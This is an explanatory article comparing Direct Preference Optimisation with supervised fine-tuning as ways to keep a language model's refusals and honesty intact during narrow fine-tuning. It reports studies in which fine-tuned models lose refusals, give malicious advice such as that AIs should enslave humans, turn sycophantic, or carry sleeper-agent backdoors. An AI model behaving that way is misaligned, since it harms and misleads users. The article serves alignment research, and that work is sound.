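# Direct Preference Optimisation compared with supervised fine-tuning for preserving a model's alignment

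## How narrow fine-tuning erodes refusals and honesty

Companies that offer large language models as assistants first train them on large amounts of text, then train them further to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests and answer truthfully. Many users then continue the training on a smaller dataset so that the model does one job well, such as writing code or answering medical questions. This is called narrow fine-tuning, and it can undo part of the earlier training. A model that used to refuse bomb-making questions may begin to answer them, and a model that gave sound advice may begin to give malicious advice on subjects that the new dataset never covered.

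Developers can try to prevent this erosion by adding a small set of examples of good behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) presents these as texts to imitate, while Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) presents them as pairs of a better and a worse answer. Comparing the two methods requires knowing what fine-tuning changes in a model and which behaviours the model loses.

### Next-token probabilities and the cross-entropy loss

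Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$, a model with weights $\theta$ outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that habitually refuses harmful requests assigns a high probability to answering them with words like "I can't help with that", and further training can lower that probability as easily as any other.

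SFT starts from prompts $x$ with target answers $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ and adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A target token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Minimising the loss makes the target answer more probable. Since probabilities sum to one, other answers must become less probable, but the loss does not specify which ones, and it has no term for prompts outside the dataset. Many of the experiments train only a LoRA adapter, a set of small low-rank matrices added to the model's layers while the original weights stay frozen (*LoRA*, 2021).

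"Alignment" here means behaviour that anyone can check by reading a model's answers. An aligned model refuses to give a napalm recipe, corrects a user who asserts that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and does not recommend fraud to somebody who needs money. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) define a misaligned answer as one that shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical actions. They exclude answers that are merely undesirable in an assistant, such as expressing a desire for more power.

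### Gradual loss under ordinary fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on that a little fine-tuning can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned two assistants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and then gave them 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories of prohibited use. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses graded 5, the worst grade.

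| Model | Fine-tuning data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (benign) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (benign) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (benign) | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The rows for benign data matter most to a well-meaning developer. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and helpful answers, so they are not strictly narrow. Like most task data, though, they are meant to make the model useful and give it little practice at refusing. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its earlier alignment, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but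 more passes over the data did not necessarily do so.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) later looked for the cause inside the model. In *RefusalGuard*, they identified a small set of directions in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that mediate refusal, and tracked them during fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. As training progressed, harmful prompts activated these directions less, the directions rotated, and the attack success rate (how often harmful requests succeed) rose. They conclude that generic forgetting does not adequately explain these changes, because the training updates act directly on the structures behind refusal. Because this evidence comes from deliberately harmful data, it may describe the slower erosion under benign data less well.

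### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues described a stranger failure, recounted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. When they then asked the model about ordinary matters, it said that AIs should enslave humans in response to a request for philosophical thoughts, and it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user tired of her husband.

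The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version published in *Nature*. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was 5.9% on a larger set of questions, so the choice of questions accounts for much of the 20% figure. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

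Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One was trained on secure code written for the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but with users asking for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the result. Betley and colleagues supposed that the difference lies in the implied intent, since providing flawed code on request needs no bad intention, whereas slipping it to an unsuspecting user suggests one.

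Several results suggest that emergent misalignment is a different problem from lost refusals. Betley's model still refused when the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe, yet the insecure-code models gave malicious answers to innocuous questions much more often than models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse and fine-tuned it on incorrect advice. It became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. A developer who checks only for refusals can therefore miss emergent misalignment completely.

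Narrow fine-tuning also reduces honesty. Dubiński and colleagues cite an accuracy of 47.4% for Betley's misaligned models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs. The original model scored higher.

Insecure code is a comparatively weak trigger for broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 queries in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly worse effect than obviously wrong ones. Newer models are also affected. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice and misaligned answers more than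 40% of the time afterwards.

Susceptibility to misalignment from fine-tuning varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause misalignment and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). They expressed each increase as a fraction of the room left for the behaviour to get worse. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Refusal rates changed by no more than about six percentage points in any model. LoRA adapters reach fewer of the relevant parts in Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may explain its near-zero result.

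Researchers can also partly predict which prompts will draw misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each test prompt lay to the training data in the original model's activations, before any fine-tuning. Closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The form of the training data mattered as well as its content, since requests for advice caused much more misalignment than the same content recast as coding tasks. The misalignment seems to spread outwards from the training data, and even when it is called "broad" it is far from uniform.

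### Scoring answers and measuring drift

Nearly all of these rates depend on a second language model that acts as judge. Betley and colleagues introduced the convention of having the judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, a requirement meant to exclude gibberish. Other studies use different cutoffs, so their rates are not directly comparable. The judge is also imperfect. When Li and colleagues graded 200 answers by hand, their scores correlated with the judge's at only about 0.6.

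Refusals need to be counted separately because the meaning of the refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines, depends on the prompts. Refusing a harmful request is the desired outcome. Refusing a factual question shows neither honesty nor dishonesty, and Domingues and colleagues exclude refusals when they score sycophancy and false answers. Refusing a harmless request is a fault, called over-refusal. A model that declined everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

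Researchers also measure how far a fine-tuned model has moved from the original, whatever the quality of its answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's probability under $p$ and its probability under $q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the original model refuses a certain request 99% of the time and the fine-tuned model refuses it half the time. If "refuse" and "comply" are the only outcomes counted, the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original is about 1.61. In the other direction it is about 0.64, so the order of the two models matters. For real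 text, researchers sum over possible tokens or answers and average the result over a set of prompts.

Fine-tuning can also include a KL penalty, which adds the model's KL divergence from a reference model, a frozen copy of the original, to the training loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a larger weight on the penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point.

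It is less clear whether staying close to the original model protects what it already knew. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets, whether it was trained with SFT or reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and losses on other tasks. Both papers studied lost abilities more than lost alignment. A model can also diverge a lot by adopting a new answer format and still refuse everything it should.

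### A few hundred examples of good behaviour

A developer who wants a model to learn a narrow task may have thousands of task examples but only a few hundred alignment examples, which are intended to keep refusals and honesty in place, because somebody has to write or check them. The alignment examples cannot cover every situation in which the model might misbehave.

Gentler training may preserve alignment only by teaching the model less of the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, found that misalignment mostly rises as the loss on the narrow data falls. They tried several learning-rate schedules on a model learning risky financial advice, and none gave clearly better alignment for the same amount of learning. The task data in that experiment were harmful, so the trade-off may be milder for a developer with clean data.

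Standard alignment questions can miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and the model looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, 25% of the answers were misaligned.

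The simplest way to use alignment data is to train the model to imitate it. For a prompt in which a user calls Sydney the capital of Australia, the developer supplies an answer that names Canberra and minimises cross-entropy on it, as with the task data. Qi and colleagues tried this with refusals. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca alone raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples lowered the rate to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. They were not surprised that the rate stayed above its original level, because the model had first been aligned through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons between answers, while the added examples only gave it answers to copy.

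For DPO, the developer keeps the prompt about Sydney and the answer that names Canberra, and adds a second answer that agrees with the user's mistake. DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the first answer relative to the second, measured against a reference model. It therefore needs a worse answer for every prompt, which a dataset of good examples does not contain.

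## Turning alignment examples into chosen and rejected answers

Researchers call the better answer in a DPO pair the chosen answer and the worse one the rejected answer. The example about Sydney looks like this in the two formats:

| | SFT record | DPO triple |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt $x$ | "Sydney is the capital of Australia, isn't it?" | "Sydney is the capital of Australia, isn't it?" |
| Chosen answer $y_c$ | "No, the capital is Canberra." | "No, the capital is Canberra." |
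| Rejected answer $y_r$ | (none) | "Yes, Sydney is the capital." |

Removing the rejected answer from a triple leaves an ordinary SFT record, so researchers can train one model on the full triples and another on only the prompts and chosen answers, then compare the results.

The label shows only which answer is better, not why or by how much. In the Sydney pair, the chosen answer is true, but it starts with "No" and contradicts the user. A model trained on many pairs like this could learn to contradict users whether or not they are right. Adding pairs in which the user correctly names Canberra and the chosen answer agrees makes this less likely.

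### Ways of obtaining the rejected answer

The most direct method is to have people compare answers. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, records crowdworkers' choices between two replies from a model. Peking University's safe-rlhf data has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both datasets are free to download, but they reflect somebody else's standards, and building a new one means paying for a judgement on every pair. SFT on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF can weaken refusals.

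Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's judgements for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at about $10,000. *More is Less* (2025) compares several other recipes for safety training. In one, the model to be trained writes several answers, and a reward model scores them to pick the best and the worst. In another, GPT-4o writes the chosen answer and the model to be trained writes the rejected one.

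For a harmful request, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer complies. Aligned models rarely comply, so to produce the rejected answers the developer needs either a model without refusal training or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). The developer must then store the harmful text safely. If the chosen answer is always a refusal, the model may also learn to refuse harmless requests, so the developer needs other pairs in which the request only sounds dangerous and the chosen answer is helpful.

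A model can also supply both answers itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, built pairs for Google's Gemma and Gemini models in this way:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as "What is the capital of Australia?"
2. Make a second version with a misleading cue, such as the user's belief that the answer is Sydney.
3. Sample the model's answer to each version.
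4. Attach both answers to the version with the cue. The answer to the clean prompt becomes the chosen answer, and the answer to the misleading prompt becomes the rejected one.

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and added a user's preference for a wrong option. For refusals, they disguised harmful instructions by wrapping them in role-play, adding adversarial text, or hiding them in a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

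People don't have to write answers for this method, but they still have to choose the clean prompts, invent the cues and design the filters. The method also depends on the model behaving well without the cue. If the model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia even without the cue, the chosen answer will be wrong too, and training will make the model consistently wrong. A model that resists every cue produces no rejected answers.

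The methods so far require the developer to guess in advance how the model will go wrong. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) instead collects bad answers during fine-tuning. The model reviews its own question-and-answer pairs against a short ethical standard, by default Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and labels each one "ethical", "neutral" or "non-ethical". Kolář then uses a second prompt to get an ethical answer to the same question, with an instruction not to refuse. The original bad answer becomes the rejected answer and the new one the chosen answer. Kolář reports that this procedure made fine-tuning take about 3% longer. Replacing the Three Laws with other standards, such as what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do, made little difference.

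Self-review can only catch faults that appear in the sampled answers and that the model recognises. When Kolář tried it on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only after a trigger, self-review found nothing until the trigger was present. A review based on the Three Laws would probably pass the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, since the mistake injures nobody, so a developer who cares about false answers would need the review to check whether answers are true as well.

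### Chosen answers that are good only by comparison

A chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, so it can still be bad. Suppose the rejected answer to the Sydney question is "Yes, and only an idiot would doubt it", and the chosen answer is a polite "Yes". The pair is a sensible example for teaching manners, but the chosen answer is still false, and SFT on it would teach the model to give that false answer politely.

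Some real sets of "helpful, honest and harmless" preference pairs include chosen answers that are better than the rejected ones but not well aligned themselves. A developer who removes the rejected answers and uses the rest for SFT trains the model to imitate this mediocre behaviour.

Geng and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from pairs of weak answers. Their "delta learning hypothesis" is that the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model already produces. In their first experiment, they removed from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, every answer written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by SFT on the chosen answers or by DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of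 knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and other skills.

| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows the mechanism more clearly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, the average hardly changed. DPO on the original pairs had taught the model to add headings but not when to stop.

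The same idea worked at a larger scale. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training, to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge, and this assumption agreed with GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time. The average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, whose chosen answers came from much stronger models, gave 63.0. *Olmo 3* (2025) similarly reports that SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made an already well-trained model worse, while DPO that preferred those answers over ones from Qwen3 0.6B gave strong gains in mathematics and coding.

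Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that classifies inputs with a single vector of weights. Let $\theta^*$ be the ideal weights, and let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ be the weights of two imperfect teachers who supply the chosen and rejected labels. All three vectors have length one. With a simplified preference loss, the average update moves the student in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$. The part of this update that points towards the ideal weights is

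$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r, \theta^* \rangle = \cos(\theta_c, \theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r, \theta^*),$$

which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however poor both may be. The rest of the update is noise from the teachers' errors. In high dimensions this noise is usually almost unrelated to the student's own errors, so it does limited harm. In one of their examples, a student with 80% accuracy can learn from teachers with 70% and 60%.

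### Unwanted differences between the answers

The difference between two answers can also teach a model something unintended. After the training on Qwen pairs, Tülu's average score for refusing unsafe requests barely changed, from 96.2 to 96.3, but its average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it passed on this weakness. This can't fully explain the drop, because resistance also fell to 82.0 with a pair of Llama models, of which the larger was harder to jailbreak, and to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data. They also blame the prompts, which may have produced few useful differences in safety, and leave open how to build pairs that improve safety.

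Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar effect on honesty. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. The rate for OLMo-3-7B rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. About half of the DPO data paired answers from Qwen3-32B with answers from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one by this measure. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers brought it down to 0.6%. SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

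Blank and colleagues found no examples in the pairs of a model giving in to a user's objection, and the chosen answers agreed with users about as often as the rejected ones did. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help. A developer who reads through the data may therefore find nothing wrong with it. Checking how the models that wrote the answers behave seems a better precaution, especially when one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones.

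Such a fixed pair of models also gives the label away through style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how much. If a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and a share $p_r$ of rejected ones, someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

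If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a classifier that looks only at bullet points can tell chosen from rejected answers with 75% accuracy, and more data from the same two models will not reduce that figure. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. For another pair of models, a simple classifier separated chosen from rejected maths answers perfectly using only formatting.

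These shortcuts may explain why Curci and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier success. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points on average when trained on judged answers from many models, but lost 0.1 with answers from fixed pairs. For three of the four models tested, unjudged answers from nine models gave better averages than fixed pairs, though still well below those from judged data. An alignment set would have the same weakness if a careful human wrote every chosen answer and a small model wrote every rejected one.

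### How much the quality of the chosen answer matters

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than that of the rejected one, which seems to contradict delta learning. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen answer from second-worst to best raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational quality, from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever answer was rejected. In a further test, better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap was held roughly constant, while widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

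Much of the disagreement is about degree. Even the second-lowest grade of chosen answers helped, raising the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8. Geng and colleagues found smaller gains when the chosen answers came from a model much weaker than the one in training, and found that widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers stopped helping beyond about half a point on a five-point scale. Both groups therefore think that a pair needs some contrast and that extra contrast soon adds little. They still disagree about chosen answers that are better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues saw little further benefit on their broad average, whereas Pan and colleagues saw a large benefit on conversation and smaller ones on mathematics and general knowledge.

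Pan and colleagues also derived the model that would minimise the DPO loss if training could reach the optimum:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for an answer, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the answer's frequencies among the chosen and rejected answers, and $\beta$ is a constant in the DPO loss. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $p_r$ cancels $p_{\text{ref}}$ and the optimum reproduces the chosen answers. Their quality then limits the model's, as Pan and colleagues argue. But developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula multiplies an answer's weight by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, if the answer is 1.5 times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones. The model can then go well past the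 chosen answers, as Llama did with its headings. Training stops far short of this optimum, so the formula shows the direction of change better than its size.

The source of the rejected answers matters too. Pan and colleagues kept the best answers as the chosen ones and sampled the rejected ones from the model as it trained. This scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 58.0 on TruthfulQA, close to the 35.8 and 57.1 from SFT on the chosen answers. When $\beta$ is small, DPO pushes down all the sampled answers about equally. Because each answer is sampled in proportion to how often the model already gives it, these pushes cancel out on average, leaving mainly the push towards the chosen answers. A developer who wants the model to learn from the rejected answers should therefore select actual failures, such as agreement about Sydney, rather than use whatever the model produces.

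These experiments support pairing chosen answers that the developer would be happy for the model to give with rejected answers that differ mainly in the behaviour being trained, although none of them used a few hundred alignment examples to protect a model during narrow fine-tuning. If the two answers are nearly identical, however, DPO can backfire.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

On-policy answers come from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy answers come from anywhere else, including people, other models and older versions of the same model. On-policy data exposes the model to its own mistakes, but the developer has to keep generating and labelling new answers as training changes the model.

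*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared on-policy and off-policy preference pairs on three models. The off-policy answers came from UltraFeedback, and the same preference model labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO.

| Model | Before DPO | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs |
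|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

For Zephyr, the order reversed after a first round of training on off-policy data. A second off-policy round brought its win rate to 23.8%, while an on-policy round brought it to 33.3%. Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages, in which a model first needs varied answers that it would not produce itself and later benefits more from high-quality answers close to its own. An assistant that already refuses and answers well is probably in the later stage, like Llama-3, although these win rates do not measure refusals or honesty.

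When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of a high-quality dataset with pairs containing on-policy rejected answers, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, but the TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7. With low-quality chosen answers, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only about two points.

Irpan and colleagues tested a related question with SFT, comparing fresh answers from the model itself with "stale" ones from older models. For sycophancy, stale answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo generally gave worse results. Results for jailbreaks were mixed. On one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless requests after training on answers from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The age of the answers may matter less than how far the model that produced them lags behind the model being trained.

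The original model is a convenient source of chosen answers, since the developer wants to preserve its behaviour. Rejected answers are harder to get from it because it seldom misbehaves without a misleading cue. Narrow fine-tuning also changes the model, so pairs that were on-policy at the start gradually become off-policy. Repeated self-review, as in Kolář's procedure, keeps the rejected answers in line with the model's current behaviour, but it can do so only after the model has begun to give bad answers.

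## The DPO loss beside the cross-entropy loss

The cross-entropy loss needs only a target answer, whereas DPO needs a loss based on a comparison between two answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived such a loss from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In RLHF, developers train a reward model to score answers as people would, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can pursue the same goal by minimising a simple loss on the pairs of answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

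### From rewards to a loss on pairs

Let $r(x, y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. RLHF looks for the distribution $p$ over answers that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its size. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives an equivalent expression:

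$$-\beta\, D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \beta \log Z(x), \quad \text{where} \quad p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $p^*$ sum to one. It does not depend on $p$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $p = p^*$. The best model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. If naming Canberra earns one point more than agreeing about Sydney, the optimum multiplies the odds of the Canberra answer over the Sydney one by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. The exponent $1/\beta$ in Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum has the same origin.

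Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An answer's reward is $\beta$ times the increase in its log-probability relative to the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The language model can therefore act as its own reward model.

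The derivation also needs a link between rewards and preferences. Rafailov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer as

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. The difference that remains is the margin:

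$$m = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss for one pair is the negative log-probability of the observed preference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta) = -\log \sigma(m)$$

This is also a cross-entropy loss, but over two outcomes (the chosen answer wins or loses) instead of a whole vocabulary.

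The derivation fits a hand-made alignment set less well than it fits human judgements. If 70% of judges prefer one answer, the best margin is about 0.85, because $\sigma(0.85)$ is about 0.7. The label on the Sydney pair never varies, so the best-fitting probability is 1, which no finite margin reaches. Training can therefore always lower the loss by widening the margin, and the KL penalty in the original objective no longer sets a stopping point. The derivation also assumes that $p$ can be any distribution, whereas in a real network every answer depends on the same weights.

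### What a training step changes

The gradients of the two losses for the same alignment example are:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right]$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so an SFT step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer. The bracket in the DPO gradient contains the same term minus the matching term for the rejected answer. A DPO step therefore moves the weights in the direction that most increases the gap between the two log-probabilities.

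The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model, acting as a reward model, gives to the wrong ordering of the pair. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero, approaches 1 when the rejected answer's reward is far above the chosen answer's, and approaches 0 when it is far below. The pair's weight in the update is $\beta\sigma(-m)$.

This weight matters because log-probabilities have no lower limit, so a model can always make the rejected answer less likely. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss, called unlikelihood training, which raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without the weight. When they asked the trained model to summarise Reddit posts, it repeated the word "when" dozens of times, which they attributed to the unrestrained lowering of probabilities.

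The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities have no gradient. They affect a DPO update only through the margin, so they change how strongly a pair counts but not the direction in which it moves the weights. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, show that SFT lacks this influence. They derive the SFT loss from an objective that also contains a reference model, but there the reference term is an added constant and vanishes from the gradient, so nothing in the loss holds the model near its starting point. As a partial remedy, they lowered the learning rate for SFT. In their best case, this raised a model's win rate on an instruction-following test after a later round of DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%.

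### The Sydney pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives "No, the capital is Canberra" a log-probability of −20 and "Yes, Sydney is the capital" one of −18. The wrong answer is then about seven times as likely as the right one. But any one exact wording usually has a tiny probability, so the model may still correct the user most of the time in other words. The table shows how the pair changes through narrow fine-tuning and a later recovery, with $\beta = 0.1$.

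| Stage | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss | DPO weight | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.05 | 20 |
| After narrow fine-tuning | −24 | −15 | −0.7 | 1.10 | 0.067 | 24 |
| After recovery | −15 | −43 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 15 |

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, whichever answer the model originally favoured. Narrow fine-tuning then lowers the log-probability of one pair's chosen answer by 4 and raises that of the rejected answer by 3, so the margin becomes $0.1 \times (-4 - 3) = -0.7$. The pair's weight, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, grows by a third. However badly fine-tuning damages a pair, its weight can at most double, because it starts at $\beta/2$ and $\sigma(-m)$ cannot exceed 1.

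The SFT loss also rises when the chosen answer becomes less likely, from 20 to 24, but it does not depend on the rejected answer. If narrow fine-tuning had left the chosen answer at −20 and only raised the rejected one to −15, the SFT loss would have stayed at 20, while the DPO loss would have risen to 0.85. A model can become more willing to agree about Sydney while remaining just as likely to produce the one correction in the dataset, and the SFT loss on that correction would not change.

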